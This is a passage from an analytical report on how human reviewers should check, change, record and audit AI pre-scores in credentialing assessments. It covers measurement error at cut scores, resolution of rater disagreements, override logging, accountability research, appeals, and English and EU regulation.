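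In the second case, the task instructions told candidates that good trainers ask questions that test understanding. The candidate pasted that sentence into the reflection, and the AI treated it as a description of what happened. In the video, the candidate only asks, "Is everyone happy with that?" That question earns level 1, which puts the candidate below both the required total and the minimum for the criterion. If the reviewer also found the missed demonstration and raised the score for explaining to 4, the total would return to 10, but the candidate would still fail because of the minimum.

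Changing a 3 to a 4 for explaining doesn't affect the result, but it is still worth doing if the 3 was an error, particularly if the candidate or an employer will see the separate scores. If the reviewer finds a 4 only slightly more fitting, the 3 should stand. A programme can reserve its closest scrutiny for material adjustments, meaning those that change the credential decision or a reported level, or exceed a preset size.

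In the last case, someone who hasn't seen the pre-score marks the right video. Even if that person gives the same scores, 3, 3, 2, 2, the rejection was correct because the pre-score was for someone else's work.

### Measurement error near the cut score

Even a careful reviewer's total contains some error. A candidate might have chosen an unusually difficult group of learners to film, or another assessor might have read the evidence differently. The standard error of measurement estimates the typical size of such errors:

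$$SEM = s\sqrt{1-r}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of candidates' totals and *r* is the reliability of the scores, from 0 to 1. If the totals for the trainer credential have a standard deviation of 2.5 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 2.5 × 0.4, or 1 point.

If the errors follow a bell curve and totals are whole numbers, a candidate whose true score is 10 would get 9 or less about 31% of the time. At a true score of 11, the chance of a false fail drops to about 7%. A candidate with a true score of 9 has a 31% chance of a false pass. These figures ignore the minimum for each criterion.

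The National Board for Respiratory Care (NBRC), a US credentialing body, publishes an error boundary for its exams, which is the score below which a fail is outside the 99% margin of error (*Accuracy of a Testing Result*, 2026). For the trainer credential, that margin would be about 2.6 points, so a fail at 8 or 9 would be inside it and a fail at 7 outside. NBRC offers the boundary to help candidates decide whether and when to try again, and how much to study first.

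A reviewer shouldn't use such a margin to turn a fail into a pass. If it justified raising a 9 to a 10, it would equally justify lowering a 10 to a 9. A score inside the margin is a reason to collect more evidence, for example from a second assessor.

Minimums for individual criteria add a further risk of error. Suppose a candidate's true level is 2, the minimum, on two criteria, and an assessor has a 10% chance of scoring each one too low. If those errors are independent, the candidate has a 19% chance of failing at least one minimum. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports that rules requiring a pass in every component tend to be less reliable than rules based on a combined total, but one of its participants worried that a combined total can let strength in one area hide weakness in another. A minimum may be worth the added risk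 for a skill that affects safety, but reviewers should then check any score that only just reaches it especially carefully.

Experts can dispute how large the error is. Gitomer and Martínez, two education researchers, argue that raters often disagree about a single teaching performance, so reliability will be modest. They found the figures reported for edTPA implausibly high. Education Week (2019) reports Gitomer's view that many candidates near edTPA's passing score may have been misclassified, while the developers stood by their technical evidence. If a programme overstates its reliability, its reviewers will trust a one-point difference too much.

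### When both readings are defensible

If the AI scores a criterion 2, the reviewer prefers 3, and trained assessors could defend either, the reviewer's preference is a weak reason to change the score. Another reviewer might have preferred the 2, so the candidate's result would depend on who reviewed it. If the programme reviews only some submissions, such changes also give reviewed candidates an advantage over similar candidates whose 2s nobody checked. Ofqual objects to such changes in school exams because they favour students who request a review over those who don't.

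Repeated disagreements of this kind may point to a problem with the rubric. AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article by the assessment company Peregrine, describes 7,406 AI scores on each of five criteria. University staff left 90% to 92% of them unchanged. The criterion they overrode most often covered assumptions, biases, other perspectives and ethics together. Of its 719 overrides, 81% were upward, most commonly from 2 to 3. Peregrine suggests that people gave credit for partial or implied evidence, while the AI required it to be explicit.

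Peregrine rewrote the criterion, which was better than relying on reviewers to keep making the same correction. Some of its client programmes review every response and others only a selection, so without the change a student's score could have depended on the programme's review policy. Ofqual likewise expects exam boards to deal with a faulty mark scheme directly, not through individual reviews.

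The instructions given to the AI can create the same kind of disagreement. Sapkota and Murshed had six model configurations grade an undergraduate mathematics exam under a strict reading of partial credit and a more generous one. The generous reading brought every configuration closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it became worse at ranking the students. Most conditions had only 28 submissions, and the researchers added the generous reading after seeing that the strict one was too harsh. They treat the two as different policies on partial credit, not as a right and a wrong answer. An awarding body should choose between such policies before scoring starts, because otherwise each reviewer will make the choice separately for each candidate.

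A reviewer who disagrees with a defensible pre-score can let it stand if the disagreement wouldn't affect the result. If it would, a second assessor should mark the work without seeing either score, so that neither the AI nor the reviewer decides the result alone. Always keeping the pre-score would let the AI decide the closest cases, though it would be simpler.

Licensing offers a precedent in the Performance Assessment for School Leaders, where one rater normally scores each task. If the total for a task falls within a set distance of what the candidate needs to pass, at least one more rater scores it independently (ETS, *How PASL Tasks Are Scored*). In *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders*, Miao, Sinharay and colleagues (2023) examined the score ranges that trigger this second rating and judged them effective. But ETS was evaluating its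 own test, and all the raters were human.

Reviewers seem able to tell errors from differences of opinion most of the time. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) looked at school exam reviews from summer 2016, the first under its stricter rule. Marks stayed the same in more than half of the reviews. In a clear majority of sampled cases where marks had changed, reviewers had corrected only genuine errors, though they made a small number of changes where there was no error.

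Reviewers still correct many marks under the stricter rule. Dennis Sherwood, who has written a book about exam grading, calculates that reviewers corrected 37.3% of the GCSE marks they examined in summer 2025, more than 150,000 in all. Schools choose which marks to challenge, so the error rate among all marks is probably much lower.

### Should a reviewer weigh the harm of a wrong decision?

A false pass and a false fail rarely do equal harm. According to *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, a false fail in medical education can mean lost time and extra work for the student, and may raise the question of leaving medical school, while a false pass can, at worst, endanger patients.

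Decision theory offers a simple rule for unequal harms. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is competent, *F* the cost of a false pass and *N* the cost of a false fail. Issuing the credential has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and refusing it has an expected cost of *pN*. Issuing is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pN*, which means:

$$p > \frac{F}{F+N}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a false pass is four times as harmful as a false fail, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

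For the trainer credential, assume a standard error of 1 point and treat every true score as equally likely before marking. If a true score of at least 9.5 counts as competent, and we again ignore the minimums, the rule gives these decisions:

| Total | Probability of competence | Equal costs | False pass four times as costly | False fail four times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
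| 9 | 31% | Refuse | Refuse | Issue |
| 10 | 69% | Issue | Refuse | Issue |
| 11 | 93% | Issue | Issue | Issue |

If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the rule gives the published cut score of 10. A reviewer who thinks a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail would in effect raise the cut to 11 and refuse someone who had met the published standard.

Few people could say whether a false pass is three or four times as bad as a false fail. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) addresses a similar problem in evaluating classifiers by proposing measures limited to a plausible range of thresholds. If a false pass is between two and five times as bad, the threshold here is between 0.67 and 0.83. The decision at 11 is then clear, but the decision at 10 depends on the exact ratio.

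The opposing view is that the standard should fix the threshold and reviewers should decide only whether the work meets it. Candidates prepare for a published rule, and two candidates with the same total should get the same result even if one reviewer worries more about risk. A reviewer who adds a private safety margin may also count the harm of a wrong decision twice, because the awarding body may have already allowed for it when it chose the cut score. *Cut scores and classification decisions*, a help page about test scores, describes adjusting score requirements to prioritize reducing one kind of error. *Cut-Score Operating Function Extensions* (Grabovsky, Pace and Runyon, 2021) models how to choose a cut score when some misclassifications carry larger penalties than others.

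Calculating costs can't replace deciding what competence means. James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* treats setting a standard as a value judgement that measurement can only assist. According to HumRRO's *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams*, a passing score with no clear link to a job-related criterion can undermine the entire credential.

The case for leaving the threshold to the standard is stronger. A credentialing body should weigh the harms of wrong passes and wrong fails once, for all candidates, when it sets the cut score and decides which cases get a second assessor. If it never discusses these harms, it may end up treating both errors as equal by default. The rubric can list any acts dangerous enough to justify a fail by themselves. A reviewer who sees a danger that the rubric doesn't cover should report it rather than take points off an unrelated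 criterion.

### Settling two different scores

When a second assessor marks a borderline submission, the programme needs a way to combine the scores. Johnson et al. (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, studied this problem for a rubric with separate criteria. The programme should choose its method before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can pick the method that gives the result they want.

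Averaging the human and AI scores works well when both are valid and their errors are independent. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the average has a standard error of about 0.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both scorers overrate polished writing, the average's standard error is about 0.9. Even with independent errors, the average is less accurate than the human score alone if the AI's standard error is more than about 1.7 times the human's. Averaging also leaves half of any consistent AI bias in the final score.

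The School Leaders assessment averages the scores when several raters mark a task, but averaging is awkward when each criterion has a minimum score. If one rater gives 1 and another gives 2, the average of 1.5 falls below a minimum of 2, even though the second rater thought the candidate had met it.

Letting the human score override the automated one, as New Zealand did in 2025, is easy to explain and makes one person responsible. But it also lets human mistakes through, so it works better for clear errors in the automated score, such as credit for copied text, than for close calls.

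A third rater helps when the first two disagree about the result. If each of three raters makes the right pass/fail decision 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. However, a programme that calls the third rater only after a disagreement misses the 4% of cases in which the first two are both wrong. *When raters disagree, then what* (2002) examined whether this procedure caught all the anomalous ratings on a test of spoken English, and its results suggest that looking for obvious disagreement is necessary but not sufficient. If an AI and a reviewer share weaknesses, they will agree on wrong results more often than independent raters would.

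Discussion between assessors can reveal evidence that one of them missed, which no formula can do. But discussion can also let the more senior or confident person win, so each assessor should record a score first. Asking the AI to justify its score doesn't replace this discussion, because a language model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong score.

HelioCampus' *Understanding Inter-Rater Reliability* describes a stricter workflow in some assessment software, which stores the lower of two scores if they are close enough and sends larger gaps to a third assessor or an adjudicator. If assessors would score a piece of work 3 half of the time and 2 the other half, one assessor gives it a 3 in 50% of cases, but two independent assessors both give it a 3 in only 25%. A programme that wanted stricter results could instead raise the cut score openly.

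Fairness also depends on who gets a second score. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* gives the example of Casey and Leila, whose responses are of similar quality. The programme happens to select Casey's response for double scoring, the raters disagree, and a supervisor settles on 1. Only one rater scores Leila's response, and it stays at 0. The company recommends a uniform procedure, such as double scoring every response and resolving every disagreement. A cheaper option is to assign a second assessor to every candidate who scores within a set distance of the cut score. This avoids most of the unfairness because the candidate's score determines who gets a second assessor.

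If a random audit finds a clear error, the programme should correct it and look for other candidates affected by the same fault. When the reviewer's score differs from the automated one but both are defensible, the programme can include the difference in its accuracy figures without changing the candidate's result.

This suggests that the reviewer's score should prevail when the pre-score is clearly wrong, and that an independent second assessor should score the work when a defensible disagreement would change the result. If the AI and the reviewer disagree about a pass, the second assessor in effect decides it. Averaging is best kept for independent human scores until the programme has shown that including the AI's score makes decisions more accurate.

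### Improper reasons for a change

Sympathy is the most tempting bad reason to raise a score. The candidate may be on a third attempt, need the credential to keep a job, or be only one point short, but none of this shows that the work meets the standard. Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* reports that the regulator criticised exam boards for doing too little to end old habits such as giving pupils the benefit of the doubt.

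Sympathy can also look like academic judgement. A reviewer who wants the trainer candidate to pass might interpret level 2 generously so that "Is everyone happy with that?" meets it. One safeguard is for the reviewer to ask whether they would give the same level for the same evidence to a candidate whose total was 14, where the point wouldn't affect the result.

Knowing the candidate is a problem whether it raises or lowers the score. A former manager may remember excellent training sessions that the video doesn't show, or an old disagreement. Under Ofqual's guidance, nobody with a personal interest in the outcome may carry out a review, which rules out relatives of the candidate. A reviewer has a personal interest if an informed and reasonable observer would see a reason for them to decide other than in good faith. ETS removes names for the School Leaders assessment, which helps, but a video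 may still reveal who the candidate is. A reviewer who recognises the candidate should pass the case to another reviewer.

Money can also create a personal interest. Ofqual gives the example of a reviewer whose salary depends on how many errors they find. A bonus for approving AI pre-scores quickly, or a target for how many to change, would give reviewers a similar reason to depart from the evidence.

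Accommodations for disabled candidates should change how a candidate shows a skill or how the programme scores it, without lowering the standard. For example, a programme may agree that a trainer with a speech impairment can use a text-to-speech device. The reviewer should then check that the AI received the device's output and didn't treat pauses for typing as poor explanation. They shouldn't add a point out of consideration for the disability. If the AI scored the video without the device's audio, the input was incomplete and the reviewer should reject the pre-score. If only the score for explaining was affected, adjusting that score is enough.

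The reviewer needs to know which accommodations the programme has agreed, but usually not the candidate's diagnosis. Someone other than the reviewer should decide on accommodations, preferably before the AI scores the work. In England, schools can challenge an awarding organisation's marking and its decisions about reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates, according to *What to do if you think there is a mistake in your results*. A reviewer who discovers an unmet need should pause the review and refer the need to whoever makes those decisions, rather than add a point to the score, because the candidate may need a chance to submit the evidence again.

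## What should be recorded when a score is changed, and does recording help?

When a reviewer changes a score, the candidate may want to know why, and the awarding body needs to find out whether the AI, the rubric or the reviewer was at fault. A good record answers both questions but takes time to write, so a programme can require a full record only for material adjustments and a brief one for other changes.

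### Which changes are material?

The three tests for a material adjustment (a changed decision, a changed reported level and a change above a preset size) identify different adjustments. Suppose the workplace trainer credential, which needs a total of 10 and at least 2 on each criterion, also awards a distinction for totals of 14 or more. The programme counts a change of two points on any criterion as large.

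| Scores before and after review | Total | Decision changed? | Reported level changed? | Large move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 → 3, 3, 1, 2 | 10 → 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 4, 3, 3 → 4, 4, 3, 3 | 13 → 14 | No | Yes | No |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 → 4, 4, 2, 4 | 16 → 14 | No | No | Yes |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 → 2, 4, 2, 2 | 10 → 10 | No | No | No |

Testing only for a changed decision catches the changes that matter most to the candidate, but it misses large AI errors on strong work. Those errors matter because the same mistake could give a weaker candidate a false pass. The reported-level test adds nothing to the decision test if the awarding body publishes only pass or fail, but it makes every change material if the body publishes every criterion score.

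The size test finds large errors anywhere on the scale but misses a one-point change at the cut score. It works better on criterion scores than on totals, where opposite errors cancel out. None of the tests flags the case in the last row of the table, although the AI got two criteria wrong. A programme should therefore use all three tests and still log the changes that meet none of them.

A size limit can also affect the scores. If a two-point change requires extra paperwork, a reviewer who thinks a 3 should be a 1 may settle for a 2. An unusually high number of changes just under the limit would be a warning sign.

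### What belongs in the record

Hospitals have long asked doctors to explain why they override automated drug warnings. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists four common purposes: to show that the doctor knew of the risk, to inform the next person who handles the order, to influence the doctor's behaviour, and to collect data for improving the warnings. Scoring records have similar uses, and each needs different information. For example, someone hearing an appeal needs the evidence, and someone repairing the AI needs to know which version produced the score.

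Here is a specimen for the trainer candidate whose score for checking understanding fell from 2 to 1:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rubric version | Workplace trainer 2.1 |
| AI version | Model name and release date; scoring instructions, version 8 |
| Files scored | Session plan, video, reflection; all complete |
| Pre-score | Planning 3, explaining 3, checking understanding 2, adapting 2; total 10, pass |
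| Final score | Planning 3, explaining 3, checking understanding 1, adapting 2; total 9, fail |
| Evidence the AI cited | Reflection, paragraph 4 |
| Evidence the reviewer used | Task brief, page 2; video at 06:40 |
| Reason code | Cited evidence is not the candidate's own |
| Explanation | "Paragraph 4 copies a sentence from the brief. In the video, the candidate asks only, 'Is everyone happy with that?' I found no question or task that tests understanding, so level 1 fits." |
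| Material? | Yes, the decision changed |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 12, who saw the pre-score at once |
| Time | Opened 10:02, submitted 10:31 |
| Second approval | Assessor 7 gave this criterion 1 at 14:15 without seeing either score |

The explanation uses three short sentences to identify the fault, locate the evidence and connect that evidence to a rubric level. "Did not meet the standard" would be quicker to write, but it would only repeat the result.

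The record should store the AI's full output as well as its version number. New Zealand's qualifications authority keeps the test results and approvals for each version of its scoring model, but ClearPoint found that the authority can't run an old version once a new one has replaced it. It therefore can't reproduce an earlier marking run. Even the same version of a language model may return a different score the second time.

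Some products already keep part of this record. When a person overrides the AI in ConnectGRC, which runs AI-scored assessments for governance, risk and compliance staff, the software stores the original and new result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. Its published list of stored items doesn't include the model version, the rubric version or the evidence. Rosenblat's *How Do You Review AI Auto-Scoring Results in Canditech?* describes hiring software in which a reviewer can replace the AI's rating by clicking a different number of stars, but the instructions don't mention giving a reason. A log of those clicks could show that someone disagreed with the AI but not whether they were right.

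### Why many recorded reasons are useless

Drug warnings provide the best evidence on what busy professionals write when software prompts them for a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overridden warnings at two Saudi hospitals. The entry was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override", which does not explain why, for another 43.4%. Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

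Longer menus don't solve the problem. Wright and colleagues collected 177 different override reasons from ten US healthcare organisations, one of which offered its doctors 100. They classed 89 of the 177 as irrelevant to drug interactions, including "patient is NOT pregnant". Doctors chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, in about 4% of the overrides that had a reason. Two of the organisations required a reason and so had one for every override, but a complete log can still contain many reasons chosen at random.

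Even a sensible reason may be hard to verify. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding a medication alert was "will monitor as recommended", which accounted for 43.9% of 496 overrides. The record doesn't show whether the doctor then did the monitoring. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, add that the pharmacists who read such reasons often find them ambiguous.

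But free text can reveal faults that a menu of preset reasons would miss. For *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) read samples of the comments that clinicians at a US hospital group had typed when overriding warnings. Of the 120 warning rules with at least ten comments, 62 were broken and another 13 needed improvement. One rule was meant to warn about low potassium, but it also fired when the potassium field contained a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital group fixed the rule, the warning appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

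What people wrote in their comments helped to identify faulty rules, but how often they commented on a rule did not. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of comments that showed signs of irritation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A short, annoyed comment from an assessor, such as "this is the brief again!", might be more useful than a polite code.

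For scoring, a menu of six reasons is probably enough:

- the AI missed relevant evidence
- the cited evidence is not the candidate's own, or doesn't fit the criterion
- the AI applied the wrong level to the right evidence
- a file was missing or the AI misread it
- the rubric supports both scores
- other

The menu should leave out "assessor's professional judgement", which would become the scoring version of "physician approved override". Each code should go to someone who can act on it. If several reviewers report that the rubric supports both scores, for example, their reports should go to whoever maintains the rubric. The prompt for the text box should be a specific question, such as "Where in the work is the evidence?", because that is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Why did you change this score?"

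Overriding a warning in these studies differs from changing a score. The doctor usually has a plan before the warning appears and overrides the warning by carrying on with that plan, whereas a reviewer who sees a pre-score first carries on by accepting it. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people fill in reason boxes than of how often reviewers will disagree with an AI.

### Does expecting to give a reason improve judgement?

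A record might also make reviewers more careful, because they know that someone may ask them to defend a score. Psychologists call this accountability. Philip Tetlock, who published a review of the research with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

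Without these conditions, accountability can change what people say without making them think harder. An experiment reported in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* supported the predictions that people who know their audience's view move towards it, people who don't know it think more flexibly, and people who have already committed to a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

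Most reason boxes appear too late by this standard. A reviewer who has already changed a 2 to a 1 is likely to use the box to defend the 1. It would be better for reviewers to note the evidence before they choose a score. If reviewers know that the lead assessor dislikes overrides, they may also accept more pre-scores to avoid an argument.

Experiments with automated aids give mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

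In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a flight simulation and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt themselves to be more accountable did check better, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. A compulsory form may therefore do little to improve checking by a reviewer who doesn't already feel responsible for the result.

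The evidence is also unclear on what people should have to justify. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (Wierenga and colleagues, 2011) compared people who had to answer for how they reached a judgement with people who had to answer for whether it was right. Answering for the process led to better judgements when each piece of information added to a total, but not when the pieces had to be interpreted together. Scoring separate criteria is more like the first kind of task, while judging a whole lesson is more like the second.

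However, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* tested both kinds of task by requiring participants to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. The only effect was that they were less confident on those trials.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss the further risk that accountability for process becomes a ritual that impresses supervisors without improving decisions. They suggest that some accountability for results can counteract this. An awarding body can introduce this accountability by planting cases for which it already knows the right result.

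A second approver won't necessarily help either. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes tests in which people working in pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that faulty automation had failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. In the specimen record, the second assessor scores the criterion without seeing the earlier scores, because someone who only reads the file and signs it may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

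There is little direct evidence from credentialing. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins notes that little research covers the two together, though she counts a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among those in which accountability improved performance. A newer experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is due to run until December 2027, but its participants forecast product demand. None of these studies had assessors check AI scores for a real credential.

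### When only changes need a reason

Asking for a reason only when a reviewer changes a score, as many programmes will be tempted to do, can discourage changes. Accepting a score takes one click, while changing it means finding the evidence, choosing a code and writing an explanation, so a tired reviewer who is unsure whether a 2 should be a 1 has an obvious reason to leave it alone.

This extra work might prevent some needless changes, which would be useful when most pre-scores are right. But it could also discourage necessary changes that are hard to explain, such as those that depend on the tone of a conversation in a video, while needless changes that are easy to explain still get through. The log would also not show whether anyone had checked the accepted scores.

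The alternative is to ask for a short note on some accepted scores too. For the trainer credential, "Video 12:10, learners fill in the checklist themselves" would be enough for a score of 2 on checking understanding. The table below assumes 1,000 submissions with four criteria each, one minute per note, 200 submissions near the cut score, and reviewers who accept almost every score.

| Accepted scores that need a note | Extra time | Main weakness |
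|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accepting stays much easier than changing |
| All | 67 hours | Notes may become routine |
| Those on the 200 submissions near the cut | 13 hours | Misses large errors far from the cut |
| Those on a random 10% of the other 800 | 5 hours | Covers few individual errors |

Requiring notes only for scores near the cut score and for a random sample would take about 19 hours, less than a third of the time needed for a full set of notes. The notes near the cut score do most to protect candidates, because a small error there can change whether a candidate passes. The notes on a random sample mainly let the programme check how people review ordinary cases, and the experiment with randomly selected justifications is a reason not to expect them to do much more.

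Reviewers should write these notes before choosing to accept or adjust, and the software shouldn't fill them in with the passage that the AI cited. Otherwise, reviewers can approve the AI's evidence with just a click. A programme can check for this by counting how often a reviewer cites only passages that the AI cited. Some overlap is natural, since the best evidence may be in one place, but a reviewer who never cites anything else may not be looking for other evidence.

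### How to read the log

The most useful first analysis is how often reviewers raise and lower scores on each criterion. If they raise 60 scores for "adapting to learners" and lower 10, the AI may be too strict on that criterion, or the reviewers may be too generous. Blind marking of a sample of the same work can show which. If reviewers raise 35 scores and lower 35, the average hardly changes, but the AI may still be unreliable on individual submissions.

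Comparing reviewers takes more caution. A reviewer who receives mostly borderline work should change more decisions than one who receives clear passes, so the comparison is fair only if the programme assigns work at random or compares similar cases. Small samples can also mislead. If reviewers normally change 8% of decisions, a reviewer with 50 submissions would change four on average, but has about a one in twelve chance of changing none or only one, even if they work the same way as everyone else.

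A low change rate can't show whether the pre-scores are accurate or reviewers are rubber-stamping them. Two hypothetical programmes have 1,000 submissions each. In each, reviewers change 20 decisions, correcting 16 errors and making four new ones.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 20 | 150 |
| Decisions changed | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions among those accepted | 4 | 134 |
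| Expected errors in an audit of 200 accepted decisions | About 1 | About 27 |

Both programmes have a change rate of 2%, but an audit of accepted decisions would quickly tell them apart. The auditors should mark the work blind, because the pre-score could otherwise mislead them too.

A high override rate is equally hard to interpret. The doctors in the Saudi study overrode 95% of all warnings, and two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. The sample overrepresented rare types of warning, and weighting the results by how common each type was would raise the figure to roughly 87%. But for warnings about newly recorded allergies, only 43% of the overrides were judged appropriate. Because a good average can hide a serious problem in one category, an audit of accepted scores also needs enough cases from each important criterion.

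A change in the override rate also doesn't show whether reviewers have become better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Between two versions of the interface, people became more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when to do so. The share of advice they overrode fell from 32.2% to 22.6% when the advice was correct and from 43.8% to 35.4% when it was wrong, though the researchers detected no effect on overrides of wrong advice.

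Model updates can also make the change rate hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 8% to 3% after an update, the new version may be better, or reviewers may find its more fluent explanations more persuasive. To find out, a programme can have the old and new versions score the same set of blind-marked submissions before it switches. It should also keep some planted cases the same across the update to see whether the reviewers have changed. New Zealand's authority plans to retrain its model before each major assessment, and keeps the old version if the new one is unsatisfactory. This safeguard depends on having a good test of the new version.

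The log can also show whether reviewers change scores more often for some groups of candidates. If they raise 12% of second-language speakers' scores but only 5% of other candidates' scores, the AI may be too harsh on second-language speakers, or the reviewers may be making allowances that the rubric doesn't permit. Equal rates are weak evidence that the AI is fair, because reviewers who share its bias won't correct it.

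A programme should decide in advance how large a gap would cause concern and who would act on it. A programme that sets the threshold after seeing the gap will be tempted to call it acceptable. ClearPoint found that New Zealand's authority had begun its own fairness analysis but had not yet documented thresholds or a response.

### Why reviewed scores make poor training data

If reviewers saw the pre-scores first, their scores contain part of the AI's error. This makes the scores less suitable for improving the AI, even though the programme already has them and a qualified person has approved each one. Suppose the AI scores a criterion two points too high on average, and reviewers, influenced by the pre-scores, correct only half of that error. The log will then show an average correction of one point. A new model that learned the reviewed scores perfectly would still score one point too high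 on average, but comparing its scores with the reviewed ones would show no error.

Accepted scores are harder to use for training than changed ones, because the log doesn't separate those that a reviewer checked carefully from those that a reviewer approved at a glance. It is better to train on blind marks from a random sample, with extra blind marks for rare kinds of submission. Training only on changed scores would overrepresent unusual work and could teach the model to alter scores that were right. The specimen records when the reviewer saw the pre-score because nobody could otherwise separate the independent marks from the anchored ones later.

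### Using the record in an appeal

A specific record lets the candidate challenge the reason for the change. The trainer candidate might reply that the reviewer overlooked a practical exercise at 12:10 in the video. Whoever hears the appeal can watch that part and decide whether it meets level 2. If it does, the total returns to 10 and the candidate passes. The programme would also learn that its reviewer and its second assessor had both missed the exercise.

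The person hearing the appeal should first score the disputed criterion from the work, without seeing the AI's score, the reviewer's score or the explanations. The record can then help them understand any difference between the scores and write a reply. An AI-generated explanation is a poor substitute for the reviewer's own, because it may not describe what affected the score. New Zealand's authority dropped a component that was meant to explain its automated marks, after deciding it did not need to explain them to individual students. It publishes general information about the system instead, but a candidate can't learn from that which passage a reviewer discounted.

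ConnectGRC's May 2026 appeals policy provides for a review by someone with at least five years' experience in the field and an answer within ten working days. The reviewer can confirm the result, change it with a written reason, or declare it inconclusive and offer a free retake. The last option makes sense when the original evidence isn't enough to determine the result. But the reviewer reads the AI's feedback along with the candidate's transcript, so the appeal may not be independent of the score it is meant to check.

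The company also shows employers the changed result beside the original, with a note that a human reviewer adjusted it. This is honest, but an employer might treat a corrected pass as weaker. An awarding body can instead keep the history in its own records, give the candidate a copy, and show only the final result on the credential.

*Move Fast, Don't Break Things*, by Workera, a company that sells AI-scored skills assessments, describes the company's own appeals process. Any learner who disagrees with a result can start a "Score Appeal", which human experts review. They sometimes reject the appeal and explain why, and sometimes award partial credit for something the AI missed. An appeal can also reveal a badly worded question or an unclear rubric, which the company then fixes for everyone. This is a sensible use of appeals, but Workera gives no figures on how many people appeal, how many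 succeed or whether its scoring improves.

The company also uses the experts' decisions as training data and claims that "every appeal injects more quality into the system". That is too optimistic, because people appeal when they think a score is too low, and hardly anyone appeals against a pass they didn't deserve. A model trained mostly on successful appeals will have many examples of harsh scoring and few of lenient scoring, so it could become too lenient. An awarding body that wants to learn from appeals should balance them with a blind audit of passes.

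## What do laws and accreditation standards require of the review?

A candidate who appeals may ask whether the score was right and whether a person really made the decision. Several sets of rules apply to the second question, and they lead to different answers.

We can compare these requirements by applying them to a hypothetical reviewer who approves sixty pre-scores an hour without opening any of the candidates' files. The software records a qualified person's name beside each result, but only the AI has examined the work.

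| Rules | Whom they bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's General Conditions | Awarding organisations that Ofqual recognises, for their regulated qualifications | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI scoring in the EU, and those elsewhere if the output is used there | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people with their personal data | In force since 2018 |
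| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, under UK law | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 17024 and the NCCA standards | Certification bodies that seek accreditation | Usually voluntary |
| Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing | Nobody directly | Professional guidance |

### England: AI may not be the only marker

About 240 awarding organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year in England, according to Ofqual's policy paper on AI (2024). In September 2023, the regulator told them all that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work breaks its rules. It cited the need for human judgement in marking decisions, possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the AI awards marks. Ofqual updated the paper on 16 July 2026, and its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, describes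 the regulatory approach as unchanged.

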